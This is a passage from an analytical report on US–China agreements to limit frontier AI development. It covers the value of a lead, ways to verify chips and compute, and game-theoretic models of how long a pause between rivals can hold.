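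OpenAI attributes the steep fall in perplexity in 2026 mostly to years of research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. It also thinks AI could produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

Skeptics have other explanations for the recent speed-up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models but AI agents were still too weak to help much. Anthropic's pace doubled in late 2025, which may have been the same change happening later. *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI improved in 2026 because it had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from all the delayed work at once.

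Wiblin doubts that automated researchers would help as much as it seems, because they would still have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments and the remaining problems get harder. Anthropic's research staff has already grown from tens to thousands without a comparable increase in the speed of its research.

AI clearly speeds up parts of AI development, but there is less evidence that it widens the lead. Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open models at three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Raschka's December estimate, based on a different index, was also three months. The lag should have grown more if the leaders' advantage were compounding strongly. Followers can also rent or download good models for their own research, so the leader's edge comes from what its best internal model can do that those models cannot.

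However, thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that a month now contains more progress than it used to. If the pace has doubled, a four-month lag is now as big a gap in capability as an eight-month lag was before. The leader penalty from compounding is probably real but modest so far, and it could grow quickly if AI takes over more of the research.

### Few developers and few chip makers

A limit on the most advanced AI would have to cover only a few developers, mostly American and Chinese, whereas fishing agreements have to cover thousands of boats. These developers also depend on a few suppliers. Goldstein writes that Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing. Google and Amazon also design chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in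 2027.

Having few participants makes bargaining simpler and makes it easier for governments to know whom to pressure. But it also makes relative position matter more, as Snidal showed by comparing pairs of states with larger groups.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that the concentration is misleading. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and visible plants, whereas the data, algorithms, compute and talent behind AI are spread across the world economy. Within a year of US restrictions on chip exports, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making advanced chips for Huawei's phones. The argument is good for algorithms and talent, which are very hard to restrict, but weaker for chips, because a country that can make some advanced chips may still be unable to make enough.

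The size of the American lead in compute also depends on American policy. Astral Codex Ten cites projections that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US government allowed sales of more advanced chips to China, the American advantage would shrink to about two to one.

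### How much is the lead worth?

On one view, a lead in AI is worth so much that nobody could compensate the leader for giving it up. Better AI would speed up research on weapons, chips, medicine and AI itself, so the leader could end up ahead in all these fields. Anthropic wrote in its May 2026 paper that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would be "enormously advantageous" by 2028.

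The opposing view is that the danger is large enough that the leader itself would want restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. In June, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It warned that otherwise, whoever continued "could inherit the lead".

Both views can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose an agreement is worth 60 to the leader if there is no disaster, and a disaster leaves the leader with nothing. If the agreement reduces the chance of disaster to 5%, its expected value is 57. The next table shows when the leader prefers the agreement to racing, assuming the leader is sure to win the race unless there is a disaster.

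| Value of winning the race | Leader prefers the agreement if racing carries a risk above | Payment the leader needs if that risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 19% | None |
| 100 | 43% | 23 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 743 |

If winning is worth 100, a follower that fears the same disaster might well give the leader something worth 23. If winning is worth 1,000, the follower probably has nothing valuable enough to offer, and the leader won't stop even if the danger is severe.

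The top two rows look more realistic than the bottom one, at least for now. A leader can't be sure of winning when its rivals are only months behind, and that doubt makes racing worth less. Anthropic describes the competition as an ongoing contest without a finish line. China's apparent willingness to trail by a year or two also suggests that it doesn't regard a lead of that size as decisive. A government that expects AI to take over AI research soon could reasonably disagree and value winning much more.

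Anthropic's two positions are compatible from an American point of view, because Anthropic argued in its May paper that safety talks with China will go best when the United States is well ahead. They are harder to reconcile from a Chinese point of view, because a treaty that froze an American lead of 12 to 24 months would resemble the naval ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 and came to resent.

### Who is the leader?

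The United States leads in compute and in the most capable models. China has abundant cheap energy and leads in many kinds of advanced manufacturing, which would help it build AI-powered robots and drones. Its best open-weight model is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects software developers with AI models, were open models from China, according to Tom's Hardware.

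The country that would give up more therefore depends on what an agreement limits.

| Limit | Country that probably gives up more |
|---|---|
| Cap on the size of training runs | United States |
| Equal ceiling on AI chips | United States |
| Freeze on AI chips at present levels | United States in planned growth, though it would keep its lead |
| Ban on releasing advanced open-weight models | China |
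| Limits on military robots and drones | China |

Astral Codex Ten describes the Chinese strategy as staying close behind in model development while using models more widely in factories, drones and other equipment. If that is right, a pause that covered only training would suit China fairly well, because it could keep using existing models. American negotiators would have reason to ask for limits on some uses of AI too. Chinese negotiators could reply that the United States would keep most of the chips.

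Companies and countries can also have different interests. OpenAI moved ahead of its American rivals after it introduced reasoning models in 2024, and Anthropic caught up after its progress accelerated in late 2025. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model in Raschka's comparison. A company that may fall out of first place within a year or two has less to lose from a freeze than the United States, which stays ahead whichever American company leads.

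## Checking a limit on AI computing

Compute is probably the easiest part of AI development for outsiders to check. The chips are expensive, only a few companies can make them, and the largest training runs need thousands of them. Inspectors would have to register existing chips, track new ones from the factory, make sure owners keep them at known sites, visit those sites and find out what the chips are doing.

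The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt AI progress, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead under the treaty, and that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

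### What the draft treaty limits

The draft measures training in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and equipment in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip).

| Activity or equipment | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² FLOP and those limits | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve |
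| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Registered and kept at monitored sites |
| Research on better general-purpose training methods or AI chips | Banned or monitored |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty would therefore stop both countries from training new models as large as their existing ones, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Both could keep running the models they had, so the leader would lose future improvements but wouldn't have to scrap anything, as under a nuclear test ban.

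Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They count operations as a substitute.

### Registering chips and following new ones

Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips. It would update the list every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count until inspectors had watched them being destroyed.

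No international register like this exists. The closest is a set of American export rules. Since November 19, 2026, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that amount at about 750 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centers, and exporters are expected to keep records of data centers' customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia has also said its data centers will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

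New chips are easier to track than old ones. TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and two or three companies make most of the specialized memory they need. The draft would put monitors at these factories and track each chip until its owner installed it. Factories that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The coalition could also cap yearly production to limit the stockpiling of chips during a pause for use after it ends. These measures are only proposals, and China's growing chip industry would make them harder to carry out.

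Chips already sold are a bigger problem. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China despite years of export controls. A US senator's office cited reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $100 million buys about 3,200.

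### Finding out where a chip is

One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server at a known place and time the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,200 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometers of the server. Delays on the network can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. The chip signs its reply with a secret key to prove its identity. Developers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

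Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). On December 3, the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law.

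The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose between location signals, inspections and company declarations. The committee's version gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*).

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether tracking would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, recalls Nvidia's staff saying privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A Washington research center concluded in September that location signals would be the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista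 que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

Nvidia has since moved toward tracking on its own. On November 30 it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. One of the very largest data centers holds about that many. Nvidia gave no start date and didn't explain how auditors would confirm locations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026).

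These measures would help the United States find chips abroad, but they wouldn't give China information about chips in the United States, and a treaty would need checks in both directions. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give Americans a way into Chinese systems, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia denies that they could. Even so, a Chinese government that agreed to a treaty would be unlikely to want to rely on servers run by an American company.

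### Gathering the chips and sending inspectors

Large data centers could stay where they are and keep their present owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach every registered cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

Inspecting data centers needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could count chips and install cameras right away if governments let them in. American officials and Nvidia already check some foreign chip buyers, but no agreement lets the United States and China inspect each other's data centers.

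Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act describes its audits only as "periodic", which doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. A smuggler who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. The INF Treaty's short-notice visits are a better model.

### How many chips can go uncounted

An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format, but in practice it does fewer. Suppose it does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Sixteen chips then do 6.4×10¹⁵ a second, so they need about 156 million seconds, or five years, to do 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format, which doubles their top speed, and that they achieve half of that higher speed.

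| Hidden chips | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ at the draft's faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 2 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 1.2 days |

A cutoff of sixteen chips is therefore reasonable for new models but weaker for improving existing ones. A cluster too small to register could pass the 10²³ limit in six months, or in about 73 days at the faster rate. This matters because developers now make much of their progress in the later stages of training, and anyone can start from a strong open-weight model.

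How many chips can safely go uncounted depends on how quickly inspectors would find them. A hidden cluster of about 80 H100 chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations within a year, while finishing within 90 days would take about 320. The new American export rule starts at about 750 H100s, which could finish the same run in 39 days. The rule may help slow Chinese companies, but its threshold is far too high for enforcing a treaty like this one.

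Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can easily find data centers with 100,000 chips, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The most worrying hidden clusters would therefore have between about 100 and a few thousand chips. A thousand H100s cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which is very little for a government.

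Small clusters might also work together, and 63 clusters of 16 chips contain just over 1,000 chips. The draft treats chips that share a task as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors would have to detect the sharing. Training across distant sites is less efficient today, and the draft would restrict research that makes it easier.

But a breach of this size would probably not overturn a lead. The 10²⁴ limit is deliberately lower than the amount of computing used to train many 2025 models, and 1,000 hidden chips would need about eight years to complete a training run 100 times the limit. As long as training methods stay the same, the low limit gives the other parties a long time to respond.

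An open breach could be much faster. A registered data center with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ operations in seven hours and 10²⁶ in 29 days. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories that make them, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but they decided that the benefits of using existing AI outweighed the extra safety. Their draft does allow for chips that the coalition could switch off remotely. Jacobs reports in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia's software can't do that. The Chip Security Act wouldn't require it either. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require advanced chips to confirm a license before going online.

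### What the chips are doing

Inspectors also have to tell whether chips are training a new model or serving customers with an old one. During training, chips exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model. Answering customers' questions requires much less communication between groups of chips. Slowing the connections between groups would therefore hamper large training runs without interrupting service to customers.

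Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and doesn't reveal any code. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections and very slow ones to the outside. But 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about 226 days, so under the draft's low limits, the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would have to check them several times a year.

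Another method is to require each data center to keep a record of its work. Inspectors would pick parts of the record at random and rerun that work to check that the results match. The data center would then have to show that its unexplained computing time was too short for a banned run. This is difficult because the inspectors must repeat the work somewhere that both countries trust not to leak it.

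After a model is trained, researchers can sometimes find evidence of which type of chip was used. Software fills a model with random numbers before training, and their pattern depends partly on the type of chip. A group called UnemploymentLabs found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in several Chinese open-weight models, including Kimi K3.1, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. The method can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law. It also works only on models that researchers can download, and a country that trained a model in secret would be unlikely to release it.

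A company could also undermine a limit through permitted work, by using chips that normally serve customers to run AI agents that do research. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have since taken over a growing share of AI research, so inspectors would now need to know something about what models were doing, as well as whether anyone was training them. Checking what models are doing is harder than checking for training, and it exposes more private information.

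### How ready the tools are

| Step | In use | Tested or being introduced | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register chips | Exporters' records | Disclosure rules in Malaysia | International register |
| Trace new chips | Export licenses | Location signals, wider use of Nvidia's software | Monitors at chip and memory factories |
| Gather chips | Large commercial data centers | – | Moving small clusters to monitored sites |
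| Inspect sites | Checks on some foreign buyers | – | Mutual American and Chinese inspections |
| Check use | Owners' monitoring software | Secure chip modes that hide data from outsiders | Bandwidth limits, repeating work in a shared data center, tamper-proof processors |

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they needed to very soon. They also found that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Both can be true because inspectors who are allowed inside data centers can do by hand much of what better chips might later do automatically.

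The two studies differ on how long the better chips would take. According to the 2024 review, engineers could design and test one kind of secure processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The 2025 draft relies on an outside estimate of two to five years for chips that could resist a government trying to cheat without getting caught. That estimate was more than a year old, but Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and didn't shorten it. The longer estimate seems safer for a treaty, and it should carry some extra weight because the studies come from the same institute and share an author, who had apparently become less optimistic.

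The dispute over location signals is partly about whether they need to catch only smugglers or governments too. The signals are probably good enough to expose many smugglers, but a government has more resources to extract a chip's secret key, which would let another device answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart therefore want stronger protection for the key before countries rely on the signals. So tracking could be feasible for export control, as Nvidia says, but not yet good enough for a treaty between rivals.

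### Better algorithms and limits on research

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, work that takes 16 chips today would take about five after one year, two after two years and one after three. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, and eventually for ordinary computers in people's homes.

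Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. A jump like that would give treaty officials little time to lower the thresholds.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Restricting research is still the weakest part of the plan, because satellites can't detect ideas and tracking people is less useful when AI agents can also do research.

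### Why inspection costs the leader more

New START allowed each side the same number of inspections. Suppose an AI treaty did the same and the leader had 50 large data centers while the follower had 10. Ten visits a year to each country would cover all of the follower's sites but only a fifth of the leader's. To give the follower equal assurance, the leader would have to accept five times as many visits.

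Large sites also need more checks. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours (one chip working for one hour). The table shows what share of a site's work over 90 days such a run would be. It assumes that inspectors repeat randomly chosen chip-hours and can always recognize a false record.

| Chips at the site | Share of its work needed for a banned run | Checks for a 95% chance of catching it |
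|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 8 |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 92 |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 931 |

The leader's biggest data centers are the easiest to find, although they are also the hardest to check for compliance. A leader with ten times the follower's compute has to accept roughly ten times as many checks.

The leader also has more secrets to protect. Under the draft, anyone who wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show inspectors all the code and data. A leader could avoid that by not training such models, but its researchers, who know the methods that followers most want to learn, would still have to answer questions from foreign officials. Arms inspectors struggled with the same trade-off between transparency and security, and the leader's AI secrets are easy to copy.

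The draft treaty would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites, which a follower would know least about and worry about most. These looser checks would make the treaty easier for a leader to sign, but Scher and colleagues concede that other parties may find them unfair.

Privacy-preserving checks could reduce this conflict. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor attached to each AI chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work and report only whether they matched. Both countries would have to trust the device, so they would probably need to design it together and examine samples before installing it.

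The leader would still have to install more of these devices, but the burden would be mostly financial and a side payment could cover it, whereas no payment can undo the leak of a training method. Until the devices exist, a leader that won't let inspectors see enough can only comply with the draft by turning its chips off. Since the leader has the most chips, it would also have the most investment sitting idle.

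## How long a paused AI leader stays ahead

An inspector who finds a secret training run helps the leader only if the leader still has time to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how much time a leader would have and how that time changes during a pause. A leader that pauses can stay ahead for longer than its lead suggests. But a long pause gradually shortens the time it has to respond to a breach, even while both countries comply.

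### Why a six-month lead can last a year

The follower in the model advances in two ways. Its own research adds an amount a each month. It also learns from the leader through diffusion, which closes a share δ of the gap G between them each month. (In the earlier formulas on cheating, δ measured patience.)

If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG a month. Starting from a gap of G<sub>0</sub>, the gap after t months is

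G(t) = (G<sub>0</sub> + a/δ)e<sup>−δt</sup> − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e<sup>δt</sup> = 1 + δG<sub>0</sub>/a. If u stands for δG<sub>0</sub>/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops, the catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + u)/δ

Suppose both countries advance 1 unit a month and the follower is 6 units, or six months, behind. The follower gets 0.2 units a month from its own research and 0.8 from diffusion. Then δ is 0.8/6 = 0.133 and u is 4, so the catch-up time is ln(5)/0.133, or about 12 months.

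| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Follower's monthly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The follower slows down because it has less and less to copy. If all its progress had come from its own research, it would have kept moving at 1 unit a month and caught up in six months.

The figures of six and twelve months come from *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan uses these two estimates to infer how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If catching up would take a year, a four-month lead implies a share of 94%, while an eight-month lead implies 58%.

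The full model adds growing compute and AI that speeds up AI research. It begins when AI can do all machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion, so the leader can stay ahead longer by guarding its secrets. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.5.

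### Slowing down without stopping

If the leader slows to a steady speed v, the gap moves toward (v − a)/δ, where a is the speed of the follower's own research. The follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a, which is 0.2 units a month in the simple example. A leader moving at 0.1 loses its lead after about 16 months. A leader moving at 0.5 stays ahead, but its lead shrinks toward 2.25 units. If it then had to stop completely, the follower would catch up in about seven months instead of twelve.

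In the full model, the leader normally spends half its compute on making AI more capable, but it could stay ahead while spending less than 1%. The figure is this low because the model assumes that the follower's own research is very slow and that cutting research compute to a quarter only halves the pace of research.

The timing of the leader's slowdown also matters. The AI Futures Project prefers regulation that caps the risk each company may run, partly because a cap would slow progress most in the late stages, when the danger is greatest. But in Gan's model, a monthly risk cap raises the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing, because the leader slows down late and the follower catches up when both have their most dangerous systems.

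A 12-month pause at the start, with the freed compute moved to safety research, lowers the chance of catastrophe to 29% if only the leader pauses and 27% if both countries do. The follower's participation in that first year therefore hardly changes the risk, though it preserves the leader's lead. The larger benefit of an agreement is that the pause can last longer. A joint pause lowers the risk to about 7% if it lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36.

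These figures all assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from the other's program. If the follower's program also finishes, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

### The price of deterring a secret advance

The second part of the model is a game in which each country either pauses or secretly advances. In each pair of payoffs, the leader's comes first.

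| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. They share control equally unless one advances alone and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Advancing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. If both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that gets away with advancing alone gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

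Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries advance. This game has no later rounds, unlike the repeated game of cheating and punishment. The only penalty is that the other country restarts its own program, which leaves both with 1.0.

Suppose inspectors would uncover a secret program at an average rate of m findings a month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The cheater escapes detection for that long with probability e<sup>−mw</sup>. Cheating does not pay if

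3.2e<sup>−mw</sup> + 1.0(1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>) ≤ 2.5

This requires e<sup>−mw</sup> to be at most 1.5/2.2, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings a month. Because the agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, neither country will accept monitoring above 1.5/27 = 0.0556 findings a month. At that rate, monitoring prevents cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

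The minimum monitoring provides only modest safety, since a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time. The agreement holds because the 32% chance of ending up in a race is just enough to make cheating unattractive. A leader that wanted to limit the success rate to 10% would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause, which would cost 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth. Governments that doubt their rival calculates this carefully would probably find the minimum too low.

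### Why the window shrinks

During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the visible gap stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips. In the model, compute doubles every six months, which doubles the follower's potential research speed every year. So the later a secret program starts, the less time it needs to catch up.

The simple example gives nearly the same result as the full model. If the follower's own research speeds up from 0.2 to 0.4 units a month after one year, its catch-up time falls from 12 months to about 8. If it reaches 0.8 units a month after two years, catch-up time falls to about 5 months. Catch-up time doesn't halve each time research speed doubles because much of the catching up still comes from diffusion, which doesn't depend on compute. The next table gives the full model's results, on a scale where a race without an agreement is worth 1.0 to each country.

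| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Findings needed a month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months and cooperation is no longer worth its cost. If monitoring costs half as much, the countries can afford enough of it through month 31.8. By then, a secret program could not catch up before the 36-month pause ends and the leader restarts on schedule. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start.

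A slow response also shortens the period in which cooperation holds. If the leader needs two months to restart after a finding, cooperation holds only through month 10.9, the same as if the leader could restart at once but compute doubled every three months.

Limiting chips would therefore help more than it might seem to, because the window in this model would not shrink if compute stopped growing during the pause. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the coalition cap chip production, which would help keep the window from shrinking, while a pause that covered only training would not.

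### Closer rivals and shared safety research

Gan recalculates the date for rivals that are more alike and for an agreement that includes safety research. The rows below use the original monitoring cost.

| Situation | Shortest window at the start, months | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: follower's own research at 13% of the leader's pace | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Follower's own research at 27% of the leader's pace | 9.1 | 8.0 |
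| Follower's own research at 42% of the leader's pace | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Equal compute, no diffusion, follower six months behind | 4.4 | Never |
| Equal compute and capability, 12-month lead decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
| Equal compute and capability, 6-month lead decisive | 6.0 | Never |
| Leader has 55% of strategic control instead of half | 12.0 | 10.8 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 25.5 |

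The baseline follower is very weak. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the United States has about ten times as much compute as China, which implies a much stronger follower. In the model, research pace rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has about 32% of the leader's research pace. That lies between the second and third rows, so cooperation would end between months 2.5 and 8. For the United States and China, that range seems more realistic than 18.9 months, unless monitoring is cheaper than the model assumes.

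Giving the leader a larger share of control makes it more willing to sign, but also shortens the agreement. The follower gains less by complying, but would gain as much as before from a successful breakout. If the leader has 60% of control, cooperation ends after 2.9 months.

The leader can cheat too. The baseline fixes the follower's time to respond to a secret advance by the leader at 12 months, however long the pause has lasted. If that time also shrinks as compute grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

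Joint safety research helps because it raises the value of complying but not of cheating. In the full model, requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research lowers the risk in a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about a third. Applying the same cut to the game's 10% risk raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6. The countries can then tolerate a window as short as 5.44 months, which extends cooperation to month 25.5. The gain disappears if the extra checks raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

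The model assumes that safety research does not speed up the follower. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities and thinks regulators would struggle to tell them apart. If that is right, matched safety research could shorten the catch-up time as well as lower the risk.

### Testing the model

Gan presents the dates as illustrations, not forecasts. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% risk from the leader's own program come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain. No evidence supports the values of 1 for survival and 4 for control, and the monitoring cost of 27 is also an assumption.

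In one of the model's runs, a breakout gives the follower only a temporary lead. The follower starts a secret program at the beginning of the pause, and the leader waits the full 36 months without responding. The follower overtakes the leader, but then it has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. A breakout in the baseline is therefore worth the risk only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example to launch a cyberattack or pressure the rival. A follower with much more compute might keep its lead.

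The threat to restart is also weaker than it looks. In the baseline game, a leader that discovers a breach can restart and recover half of strategic control, worth 2, if it survives the race. Its chance of surviving is 60%, so the expected gain is 1.2. Restarting also reduces its payoff by 0.6 compared with waiting and adds 20 percentage points to the risk that it doesn't survive, and survival is worth 1. These losses total 0.8, so the leader restarts for a net gain of 0.4.

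But the full model puts the risk from a race at 80% at the start of the pause, not 40%. Restarting then recovers only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for the leader, less than the extra 0.6 it loses by doing so. The leader would rather wait even if it caught the follower cheating, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, and the leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the original monitoring cost, cooperation is possible only from then until month 10.4.

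A much smaller danger doesn't help either. If the leader's own program carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, its threat to race is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less. Cooperation then holds only through month 0.1, or month 5.3 with monitoring at half the cost. The 18.9-month figure depends on a danger high enough to make a pause valuable but low enough for the leader to risk a race. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a five-year joint pause, would need far better terms than the baseline to last.

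The game also gives both countries the same monitoring cost, although inspections would probably burden the leader more. If the leader's cost were twice the follower's, the leader would refuse from the start, but the follower could cover part of the leader's cost up front. Together, the two countries gain 3.0 and lose 81 times m, so they could bear an m of up to 0.037 findings a month, enough for cooperation to last between five and six months. This calculation follows Gan in leaving out any secrets that inspectors might learn.

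### Does a bigger lead make a race safer?

The follower's research program takes a fixed path in the full model. In earlier models, each side instead chooses how much risk to take, so the size of the lead affects how both behave.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

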